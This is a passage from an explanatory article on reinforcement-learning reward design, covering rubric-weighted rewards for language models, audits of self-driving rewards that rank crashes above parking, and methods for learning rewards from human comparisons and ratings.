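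On a group of general and academic benchmarks, the model averaged 66.25 when trained only on final answers and 68.04 with the rubric reward. Its average on visual mathematics, charts and logic rose from 61.94 to 62.45. None of the comparisons removes the veto, so they don't show whether it helped.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a veto with plain sums. It also tests a rule based on the lowest criterion score and its own method, which changes the weights during training. The table gives averages over six benchmarks for writing, emotional understanding, science, health and general requests.

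| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.82 | 49.98 | 54.42 |
| Veto | 40.19 | 53.70 | 61.38 |
| Lowest score | 40.59 | 53.96 | 61.30 |
| Sum, equal weights | 43.49 | 58.01 | 65.47 |
| Sum, weights from GPT-4o | 43.25 | 58.64 | 66.36 |
| Focal Reward, from equal weights | 45.68 | 60.02 | 67.91 |
| Focal Reward, from GPT-4o's weights | 45.25 | 59.96 | 68.86 |

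The veto averaged 3 to 5 points below the sums, probably because when every answer in a group breaks the rule, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from their other differences. But these benchmarks measure general quality, and a hospital might accept a lower average in exchange for fewer dangerous answers. The table doesn't show whether the veto reduced the number of dangerous answers.

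The two rows for plain sums also support the earlier result on labels. Replacing equal weights with weights chosen by GPT-4o changed the average by less than one point on all three models.

### Shifting weight to unmet criteria

Huang and colleagues' method addresses a different weakness of fixed weights. A model soon learns to write fluently and follow a format, but these criteria keep the same weight in the reward. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for role play in the first person, and a fluent, detailed answer that wasn't in the first person ranked high under the fixed weights.

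Focal Reward recalculates the weights for each group of eight answers:

1. Score every answer on every criterion and calculate its reward with the starting weights.
2. Average the scores on each criterion, counting the better answers more. Dividing by the maximum score gives a level P between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each starting weight by (1 − P)², so that criteria the answers already meet lose weight. (A small added constant keeps the factor above zero.)
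4. Rescale the weights to their original total and calculate the rewards again.

Suppose an Essential criterion has a starting weight of 1.0 and an average score of 9 out of 10, and an Optional one has a starting weight of 0.3 and an average score of 4. Before rescaling, their weights become 1.0 × 0.01 = 0.01 and 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108, so the Optional criterion weighs almost 11 times as much as the Essential one. The Essential criterion would regain the larger weight if its average score fell below about 6.7.

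This can be a sensible way to train a model, but the method can't distinguish a criterion's importance from its difficulty. If answers pass a safety check 90% of the time, stakeholders may still care much more about the 10% that fail than about answers that lack vivid examples.

Huang and colleagues report that their method had higher pass rates than fixed weights in all six comparisons on criteria that the untrained model handled badly. For Qwen2.5-7B on general requests, the pass rate on these criteria rose from 39.2% to 47.4%, while the pass rate on easy criteria fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. The method also beat the best fixed-weight sum on all six benchmarks for every model. Freezing the weights after the first calculation lowered the average score on the general benchmarks from 48.62 to 46.04.

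Huang and colleagues also found that the starting weights made little difference to the final ones. On one model, the final weights reached from equal starting weights and from GPT-4o's had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical proportions. The researchers present this as robustness, since a designer doesn't need good starting weights. It would be a problem for stakeholders, because their priorities enter the reward only through the starting weights.

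However, a similarity of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four equal weights have a similarity of 0.94 to the weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Huang and colleagues also compared averages over groups of criteria with similar room for improvement, so individual criteria could differ more. The reweighting clearly reduces the influence of the original priorities, but the similarity doesn't show that it eliminates that influence.

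### Estimating quality instead of adding points

Yazdani and colleagues drop the points altogether. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, treats a rubric like an exam and uses the statistics that exam designers use to compare questions. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability

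$$P = \Phi\big(a\,(z - b)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of z that best explains the judge's verdicts, given a starting assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero. A neural network predicts a and b from the question and the text of the criterion, and training updates it as new verdicts come in.

If two criteria each have a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 2, and quality has a variance of 1, an answer that meets only the easier criterion gets an estimated quality of about 0.4, and one that meets only the harder criterion gets about 0.6. If the easier criterion is Essential and the harder one Optional, the weights in *Rubrics as Rewards* would reverse that order, giving the answers 77% and 23%. In the statistical model, meeting a hard criterion is evidence of a good answer, whether or not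 anyone cares much about that criterion.

Yazdani and colleagues distinguish between a criterion's points, which represent how much it should count, and the information its verdict gives about quality, which their model measures. They prove that, under the model's assumptions, if two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points can extract the most information at every level of quality.

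Ignoring the points in training didn't lower the points score. The table shows the average share of available points that Qwen3.5-4B earned across four datasets. POW3R and DIVA keep a weighted sum but adjust the weights according to how much the answers differ on each criterion.

| Training reward | Share of points |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| Fixed points | 73.8% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
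| Rubric Response Theory | 75.5% |

The advantage didn't carry over to two other models. One met 0.2 percentage points fewer criteria with the new method than with fixed points, and the other met 0.1 percentage points more. Each result comes from a single training run, so the gain on the first model may be partly luck.

The method also saves money by having only some of the criteria judged. A model trained this way with half the criteria judged met about as many criteria as a model trained the ordinary way with all of them judged. The method selects criteria by how informative they are, so it would be likely to skip a safety check that nearly every answer passes. But a stakeholder who labelled that check Essential might want it judged every time.

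A larger limitation for stakeholders is that the model assumes that each answer has a single underlying quality and that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. This is reasonable for a chemistry question with one correct explanation, but wrong for a rubric that asks for both brevity and full detail, since meeting one criterion makes meeting the other less likely. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs, but then someone would again have to decide how much each quality counts.

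### A reward that falls as priorities are met

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a small language model to write research proposals and describes its reward as lexicographic. A judge checks nine criteria and gives 1 or 0 for each. The five primary ones are grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, handling of risks, and method. The four secondary ones are layout, writing, innovation and length. With p primary and s secondary criteria met, the printed formula is

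$$r = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 4 \\ p + s & \text{if } p \le 3 \end{cases}$$

The paper's text describes the same rule, which is meant to stop secondary criteria from distracting the model once it has met nearly all the primary ones. But at that point a draft also loses the points it has already earned for secondary criteria.

| Primary criteria met | Reward with no secondary criteria | Reward with all four |
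|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The reward ranks drafts in a way that a strict priority order never would. The highest reward, 7, goes to a draft that meets only three of the five primary criteria and all four secondary ones. Meeting a fourth primary criterion as well lowers the reward to 4. A draft that meets all nine criteria scores 5, the same as one that meets a single primary criterion and all the secondary ones.

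The effect on training is hard to judge from the results. In tests, the trained model met an average of about 1.5 primary criteria in its first drafts and 3.2 after one round of feedback, compared with 1.1 and 2.7 for the untrained model. Training probably helped because most drafts met three or fewer primary criteria, and in that range the formula simply counts all nine criteria. The 3.2 average is close to where the reward peaks, but some primary criteria were also hard to meet. After feedback, only 31% of drafts passed on feasibility and 35% on risk.

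*EvoIdeator* describes weaker results on innovation and length as an expected result of putting primary criteria first. But after feedback, the trained model did better than the untrained one on innovation (47% versus 41%) and worse only on length (18% versus 33%). The formula also gives full credit for length to any draft with three or fewer primary criteria, so it doesn't explain the lower length score well.

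A weight of 5 on each primary criterion and 1 on each secondary one would rank individual drafts correctly, because the secondary criteria add up to at most 4. A draft that met three primary and four secondary criteria would score 19, while one that met only four primary criteria would score 20, and one that met only five primary criteria would score 25. As with the warehouse robot, the model could still gain by trading primary criteria for secondary ones, because training maximises the average score. A model that met all four secondary criteria in every draft would average more than one that always met four primary criteria and no secondary ones, as long as it met three primary criteria in fewer than 80% of its drafts and four in the rest.

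## Testing weights by the trade-offs they imply

The *EvoIdeator* formula can rate a draft that meets seven of its nine criteria above one that meets all nine. A designer could have found this flaw before training by scoring two drafts whose ranking everyone would agree on. Knox and colleagues recommend this check for reward functions in general, and also recommend calculating how much risk is acceptable under the reward function. Both checks take only arithmetic, and stakeholders can judge the results without knowing what a weight is.

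### Comparing two outcomes

People find it hard to give an outcome a score, but they can often tell which of two outcomes is better. Let a trajectory τ be the record of one attempt at a task, such as a drive or a shift, and let G(τ) be its return. For any two trajectories that people can put in order, a sound reward must satisfy

$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B)$$

where ≺ means "is worse than". A single pair that breaks this rule proves that the reward has a flaw, and the flaw is serious if people strongly prefer the outcome that scores lower.

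A warehouse robot could stay parked, or it could make 45 deliveries, hit a shelf and be out of service for the rest of the shift. Presumably everyone would rather leave the robot parked than send it out to a certain collision. With the earlier weights of 9 per collision and 5 per delivery, the first outcome scores 0 and the second scores 45 × 5 − 9 = 216, so the reward fails by ranking the second outcome higher.

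The reward passes the check whenever K is above 45. At K = 100 it passes but still selects Fast, which has a collision every ten shifts. The check catches gross errors, but passing it doesn't show that the weights are right.

Comparing outcomes can also expose a bad measurement. One obvious measure of a car's progress is the share of its route it has covered. On this measure, a taxi that always stops halfway does as well as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather have the taxi that cancels. Changing the weight on progress can't fix this, because both taxis earn the same average reward for progress at any weight.

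### How much risk a reward accepts

Take three outcomes A, B and C, from worst to best. B is a safe default, such as not driving. C is what happens if a risky choice works out, and A is what happens if it goes wrong. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which the reward rates the risky choice and the default equally:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{G(B)-G(A)}{G(C)-G(A)}$$

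In an example from Knox and colleagues, a crash scores −10, staying put scores −5 and a successful drive scores 10. Driving and staying put have the same expected reward when the chance of success is 5/20 = 0.25, so this reward favours driving as long as more than one trip in four succeeds.

If a collision doesn't end the robot's shift, there is a simpler version of the question: how many collisions per shift would make 90 deliveries no better than parking? With weights of 9 and 5, the answer is

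$$\frac{5 \times 90}{9} = 50$$

If each delivery earns 5 points and each collision loses 9, a shift with 90 deliveries scores higher than staying parked as long as the robot has fewer than 50 collisions. A manager may not know whether weights of 9 and 5 match her priorities, but she can immediately reject 50 collisions a shift as too many.

In general, the limit is 90/K collisions per shift.

| K | Collisions per shift at which 90 deliveries tie with parking | One collision every |
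|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 50 | – |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.1 shifts |
| 600 | 0.15 | 7 shifts |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 111 shifts |
| 100,000 | 0.0009 | 1,111 shifts |

Comparison with parking is a weak test, because the warehouse usually has better alternatives. A designer can repeat the calculation with Cautious as the default. Raising deliveries from 60 to 90 then justifies up to 30/K extra collisions per shift. At K = 600, that is one extra collision every 20 shifts. If the stakeholders would refuse that trade-off, K is too low.

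### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied both checks to published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications, studied ten closely and could estimate returns for nine. In the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible. For each reward, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Under seven of the nine rewards, the car that crashed scored higher. The table shows five of the nine.

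| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short drive through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Turn at a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with imitation learning | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |

(For the drive through a crowd, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71. The reward formula gives about −2,342 at the stated speed, and the indifference point in the paper matches that figure.)

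In the last three rows, the crash scores about half as much as the successful trip, because the car has collected half the driving reward and the collision penalty subtracts almost nothing. In the imitation-learning task, hitting a pedestrian subtracts 100 points, which the car earns in less than 0.2 seconds at 60 km/h. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so wrecking the car cancels the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash in that task lowers the total reward mostly by ending the trip early.

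The two rewards that passed still accepted a lot of risk. In the crowd, driving beats parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in 26, and each trip is only 40 metres long. At the junction, the limit is about one attempt in six. Knox and colleagues converted these limits into distances with

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length in km}$$

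where 0.5 stands for the half trip before each crash. The results are 1.02 km for the crowd and 0.11 km for the junction.

For comparison, they estimated how far a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17 travels per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable. The estimate is rough and counts only collisions reported to the police, but neither problem is likely to explain so large a gap.

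Some caution is still needed because one of the seven failing rewards was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't be held to road standards. They also had to assume speeds and route lengths for several tasks, though they expected other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. Only one of the ten papers gave the full reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the others by writing to the researchers.

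The ten papers date from 2017 to 2020. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that many driving rewards still used a single hand-set penalty for every collision, so a slow bump received the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Others varied the penalty with the car's speed or with what it hit. The researchers repeat the warning that a car may score higher by hitting an obstacle than by waiting behind it, and they propose a framework for validating rewards as future work. This suggests that checks like those from 2021 were not yet routine.

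### Whether a realistic penalty stops learning

Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. Early in training, an agent crashes often, so under a heavy penalty it may correctly learn that staying still is its best option, and then never get the practice it needs.

Suppose an untrained warehouse robot makes 40 deliveries per shift and has a collision every second shift. If each delivery earns 1 point and each collision loses K = 10,000 points, the robot averages −4,960 points per shift, compared with 0 if it stays parked. Driving scores higher than parking only if K is below 80, which is far lower than most stakeholders would accept for the finished robot.

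Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or keep the true weight in the task's definition and temporarily train with a smaller one. The designers could begin training at K = 50 and raise K to 10,000 as the robot improves. A fixed low weight is a poor solution, since a penalty that suits a beginner will be too small for an expert. The temporary weights do no lasting harm if training continues long enough at the true weight, but if it stops early, the robot may keep a policy that suits K = 50.

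This is a form of reward shaping, which means adding or changing rewards to guide learning. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly used shaping, usually by rewarding behaviour that tends to go with good driving. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, only two acknowledged it.

Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining the collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risky driving, based for example on the time left before a collision at the current speeds. This second term is shaping by Knox and colleagues' standard, because a close call isn't an injury. It may well help a car learn, but it could also change which outcomes score highest, so the designer should write down the true reward separately and use that for the two checks.

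### What happens when experts tune rewards by hand

All eight driving teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had also designed their most recent reward this way.

They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a small problem. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

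83% of the final rewards had the right optimal policy when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 at every step, whereas it risks getting thirsty on the way to the food.

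The order of the four numbers looks reasonable, and the participant chose them by asking how good each situation was. Of all participants, 83% reasoned this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. A designer who converts importance labels into rewards could easily make the same mistake, because the labels also reflect how good something is but not how often the agent will collect the reward for it.

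Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward works well with one algorithm but badly with others. They tested each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. This definition of overfitting is generous, since the participant may have been using a different algorithm.

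A larger computer experiment gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a tau of only 0.07, so a reward's rank at one setting gave almost no information about its rank at the other.

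This was one toy problem, and it had a known measure of success, which stakeholders' problems usually lack. Still, it shows that a weight tuned by watching a trained agent may partly reflect what suits that agent's learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Stakeholders would approve the first version, and engineers could adjust the second.

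Knox and colleagues also suggest that, if a trained robot does something undesirable, the designer compare the return of its trajectory with that of the same trajectory with only the bad behaviour removed. The reward is probably at fault if the bad version scores higher, but if it scores lower, the algorithm has more likely failed to find the best policy.

### Scoring a reward on many comparisons

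*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison of two outcomes into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or of policies' typical results. The same set is then ranked by return under the reward function, and the coefficient measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is based on a version of Kendall's tau that allows ties, and it also works if the person ranks only some of the set.

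*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested whether the score helps people who design rewards by hand. When participants could see the score, they designed rewards that produced more successful policies and reported 30% less mental workload, though they still went through 40 rounds of revision.

A reward with a high coefficient may still select the wrong policy. Suppose a manager ranks the robot's policies Cautious, Brisk, Steady, Parked, Fast, which is the order at K = 3,400. A reward with K = 3,300 swaps only the top two and scores 0.8, but it selects Brisk, which has ten times as many collisions as Cautious. A reward with K = 10,000 gets two pairs wrong and scores 0.6, but it selects Cautious. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a designer should also check which pairs the reward gets wrong.

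### Asking stakeholders to choose

The designer can also use the same comparisons to set the initial weight. Suppose the warehouse runs three shifts a day, so a thousand shifts take about eleven months. The designer tells the manager that Cautious makes 60 deliveries per shift and hits something about once a year, while Brisk makes 90 and hits something about eleven times a year. The manager chooses Cautious. The designer then asks whether she would rather leave the robot parked, and she says no.

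Choosing Cautious over Brisk means K is above 3,333, and choosing it over Parked means K is below 60,000. Cautious is the best of the five policies throughout this range, so these two choices are enough to select the policy without deciding whether a collision is worth 5,000 deliveries or 50,000.

This method works best when the questions are about policies on either side of a switch point, which a weight sweep can locate. Like swing weighting, it shows the manager how much of each objective is at stake, but she compares whole policies that she might actually get.

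With energy included, each answer rules out combinations of two exchange rates. If m is the number of deliveries that one kilowatt-hour is worth, choosing policy X over policy Y implies

$$\Delta D - K\,\Delta C - m\,\Delta E > 0$$

where ΔD, ΔC and ΔE are the differences in deliveries, collisions and energy between X and Y. On a graph of K against m, every answer draws a straight line and removes everything on one side of it. The designer can stop asking when the same policy is best everywhere in the area that remains.

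Sometimes no weights fit the answers. For example, no K fits a manager who prefers Steady to both Cautious and Brisk. She may have made a mistake, so the designer should ask again. But if she has to ship 70 parcels on every shift, her choice makes sense and the weighted sum is the wrong way to represent it. A questionnaire that asked her for a weight would have hidden this problem, because she would have given a number anyway.

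### Learning a reward from many choices

With hundreds of choices, a program can fit the reward. A common approach assumes that someone chooses x over y with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\,(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

where r is the reward and α measures how consistently people choose the option with the higher reward. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they almost always choose the better option. The program looks for the reward that makes the observed choices most likely.

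The result depends on this assumption. Suppose 80% of a group choose Cautious over Brisk. K is about 3,490 if α is 1 per delivery, and about 4,870 if α is 0.1. Comparing more pairs would help to separate α from K, but the formula would still treat disagreement between people as inconsistency. Four safety officers and one operations manager could produce the same 80% as five people who are each unsure. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that many algorithms for learning from preferences, including some used to train well-known language models, assume one of only two models of how people choose.

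Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, fit a ranked list of rewards instead of one. For each reward, their method estimates a threshold ε below which a difference doesn't matter. The probability that x is significantly better than y on reward i is

$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x) - r_i(y) - \varepsilon_i)}}$$

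A lower-ranked reward affects the choice only to the extent that the options do not differ significantly on the higher-ranked ones. The method learns the rewards, their order and the thresholds from the choices alone.

The method was tested on simulated cancer treatment. The top priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold, and the next was to shrink the tumour. From 1,000 comparisons, the method learned to predict new ones with 92.4% accuracy, against 89.1% for a similar method with a single reward. Policies trained on the ordered rewards beat the simulated clinicians' decisions in 71.5% of comparisons, against 65.7% for policies trained on the single reward. However, the simulated experts chose using the same kind of ordered model that the method fits. The advantage was smaller when their preferences came from a single reward.

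In the method's other application, Hüyük and colleagues analysed real decisions about 3,942 livers that became available for transplant in the United States in 2019. They asked how the allocation balanced a patient's need, measured by how long the patient would survive without a transplant, against the benefit, measured by the extra days of life a transplant would add. Using the single-reward method, they found a constant exchange rate, with one day's difference in need offsetting about 1.6 days of benefit.

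In the ordered model, the trade-off rate between need and benefit was nearly constant only while two patients' needs differed by less than 60 days. Beyond that, the benefit needed to offset the difference rose steeply, and above 65 days almost no benefit was enough. Allocation therefore looked like a weighted sum for small differences and a strict priority for large ones. This pattern describes what the system did and doesn't show that patients or doctors would endorse it.

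Thresholds between pairs can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the manager ignores differences of up to 0.006 collisions per shift. She prefers Steady to Cautious and Brisk to Steady, because each makes more deliveries and the difference in collisions is too small to matter. But Brisk has 0.009 more collisions per shift than Cautious, so she prefers Cautious to Brisk, and none of the three is best. Hüyük and colleagues acknowledge that their model allows such cycles, which a single reward can't represent.

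### Learning a reward from ratings

When people compare two bad robot trajectories, their choice shows only which one is less bad. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) instead have people rate one trajectory at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good. Their method, R4, repeatedly takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by the return the current reward predicts, and adjusts the reward to reduce the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

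Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards with the lowest error are exactly those that rank every trajectory from a higher class above every trajectory from a lower one. The proof assumes that people rate without error according to a fixed reward, and that the program can represent that reward.

Even then, ratings narrow down the weights but don't determine them exactly. Suppose the manager rates Cautious as good, Steady and Brisk as neutral, and Parked and Fast as bad. Every K between 3,333 and 9,000 fits her ratings perfectly, so more training can't narrow the range. The choice of K doesn't matter here, because Cautious is best across that range.

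In simulated robot tasks with automatically generated ratings, R4 learned faster than four rival methods in three of six tasks and reached higher final returns in four. Eight people then gave 100 ratings each in one or both of two tasks. They used 4 to 12 rating classes, and some put only one trajectory in a class. R4 still beat an earlier rating method in both tasks, and participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

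The study measured success by each task's built-in reward, but participants often gave different ratings to trajectories that scored about the same on it, so they evidently cared about something it left out. The results therefore show that people's ratings can train a competent robot, but not that the robot does what those people wanted.

Ratings and choices both give little information about rare events. If the manager rates 100 recorded shifts of Brisk, she will probably see about one collision, and in 100 shifts of Cautious she will most likely see none. If she compares pairs of Brisk shifts, only about 2% of the pairs will include a collision, so a reward with K = 0 could predict 98% of her choices correctly. Showing her each policy's yearly totals would give the program more to learn from. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing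 the right one, but calculating the indifference point would reveal this failure immediately, because at K = 0 no number of collisions makes parking the better choice.
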